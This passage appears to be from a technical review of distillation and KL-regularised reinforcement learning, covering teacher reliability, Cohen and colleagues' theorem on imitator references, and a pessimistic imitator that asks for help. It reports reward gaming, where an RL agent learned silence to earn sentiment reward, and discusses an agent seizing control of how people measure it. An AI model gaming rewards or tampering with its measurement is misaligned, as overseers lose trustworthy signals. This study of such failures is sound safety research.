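Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Where to Trust the Teacher*, tested how well a teacher's scores identify correct answers by comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem at 19 points during a distillation run. The teacher scored the wrong answer higher in 39% to 51% of pairs across those points, where guessing would give 50%. Their method therefore checks correctness separately and reduces the teacher's influence on tokens where its prediction is uncertain. It beat the best alternative by only 0.9 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 0.6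 points with a 4-billion-parameter one, so most of the problem remains.

Sometimes the teacher's scores give the student too little direction. In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) distilled two teachers into a Qwen2.5-Math student with 1.5 billion parameters. Training was stable with a larger model from the same family as the teacher. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, scores fell, gradients spiked and answers kept getting longer within about 100 steps. The researchers attribute this to the teacher giving most of the student's text a very low probability, which signalled that the student's tokens were bad but not which ones to write instead.

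Their remedy trains the student on the teacher's most probable next token at each point in the student's text, adds a reward for correct answers, and gradually phases out the teacher. A 7-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 45.6 on mathematics, compared with 43.4 for reinforcement learning alone and 25.7 for ordinary on-policy distillation. The single-token experiment suggests that many of the teacher's tokens do not help the student. The correctness reward and the phasing out of the teacher probably limit the harm. Similarly, RLAD lost little accuracy with a weak teacher because the reward set the direction of each update.

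Before distilling, a developer can repeat the ranking test from Cui and colleagues on a few hundred of the student's answers. If the answers the teacher scores highest are no better than the rest, the developer should fine-tune the student first, add a correctness check or choose another teacher. During the run, the developer can track the share of answers that reach the length limit, which will show a collapse that isn't visible in the loss. The ranking test is also useful for DPO with a teacher as the reference, because a teacher that overrates the student's rejected answers produces the wrongly ranked pairs described earlier.

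### The reference is an imperfect imitation of people

Developers may treat the reference model as a stand-in for people they trust, and assume that a student close to it will behave acceptably. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this assumption fails when the reference model has only learned to predict those people.

The argument starts with the direction of the KL divergence. Training an imitator makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, so the imitator gives a reasonable probability to the things people do, but it can also give some probability to things they never do. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. KL(person ‖ imitator) can be as low as 0.01 nats. If a student copies the imitator exactly, KL(student ‖ imitator) is zero but KL(student ‖ person) is infinite.

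An imitator should leave such probabilities above zero, because in a situation unlike any in its data, there are many actions the person might take. Reinforcement learning can then find the action with the highest reward and make it common. A KL limit of 0.1 nats lets the student raise a one-in-a-million action to about 1.2%, a limit of 1 nat allows about 9.5%, and a limit of 10 nats allows 76%. These figures are the same for good and bad actions, so the student can learn a rare bad action as easily as a rare good one if the reward favours it.

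The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any objective and any kind of event that has never happened before, some policy can achieve almost the highest possible value on that objective once the event happens, while keeping its total divergence from the imitator below a fixed limit. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the objective, the event and one number related to the target value. It doesn't depend on how well the people behaved, how much data the imitator saw or how long the policy acts.

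The proof takes any explanation of how people behave and adds a clause saying that they will maximise the objective once the event occurs. Data from before the event fits both versions equally well, so the imitator has to give the longer one some weight. If the clause is 100 bits long, following it moves a policy about 69 nats from the imitator in total, roughly as far as DPO moved the larger Pythia summariser of Song and colleagues from its reference model.

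This matters if the highest-scoring behaviour is harmful, for example if an agent could get the most reward by taking control of how people measure it. More data would help very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly, so simple new events keep occurring. However, the theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and a real training run might not find it.

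### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Their experiment used Mixtral, a large language model with only pretraining, as the imitator. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A sentiment classifier rewarded the agent when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation, so even the larger cap averages only about 0.08 nats per token.

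The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing because its silence usually led to an empty reply from the student, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which staying silent added very little. When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded turns into the conversation. GPT-3.5 preferred Mixtral's original conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

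Ten nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations features a teacher who repeatedly ignores the student, so they infer that the agent's behaviour was further from people's than from Mixtral's. They did not measure how often this happens in the training data. With the same limit on total divergence, longer conversations contained at least as high a share of empty replies, even though the divergence per token was lower. A developer should therefore track divergence over a whole conversation and look for a large divergence at the start followed by almost none.

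The experiment supports part of the argument by showing that reinforcement learning can exploit a simple behaviour to which the imitator assigns a low but non-zero probability. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show that the best policies for a reward are usually simple. Mixtral is also far from their ideal imitator. Giving no reward for empty replies would also have removed the incentive for this particular failure. Many reasoning runs, including those of Liu and colleagues, now omit the KL penalty and rely on the reward and early stopping to limit exploitation.

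### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the imitator with a more pessimistic one. It keeps every explanation of people's behaviour that is still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one explanation gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The pessimistic imitator uses 0.7 and 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.2, a person chooses the action.

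If the true explanation is among those kept, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A student within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person, and can never take an action the person would never take. The true explanation provably stays in the set with high probability if the rule for discarding explanations is cautious enough. An earlier result shows that requests for help become rare over time.

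Nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and the paper doesn't test an approximation. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of explanations, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility. The method also limits how far a student can surpass the people it learned from. For less dangerous uses, a developer could still compare several reference models on unusual prompts and send a person the prompts on which the models disagree.
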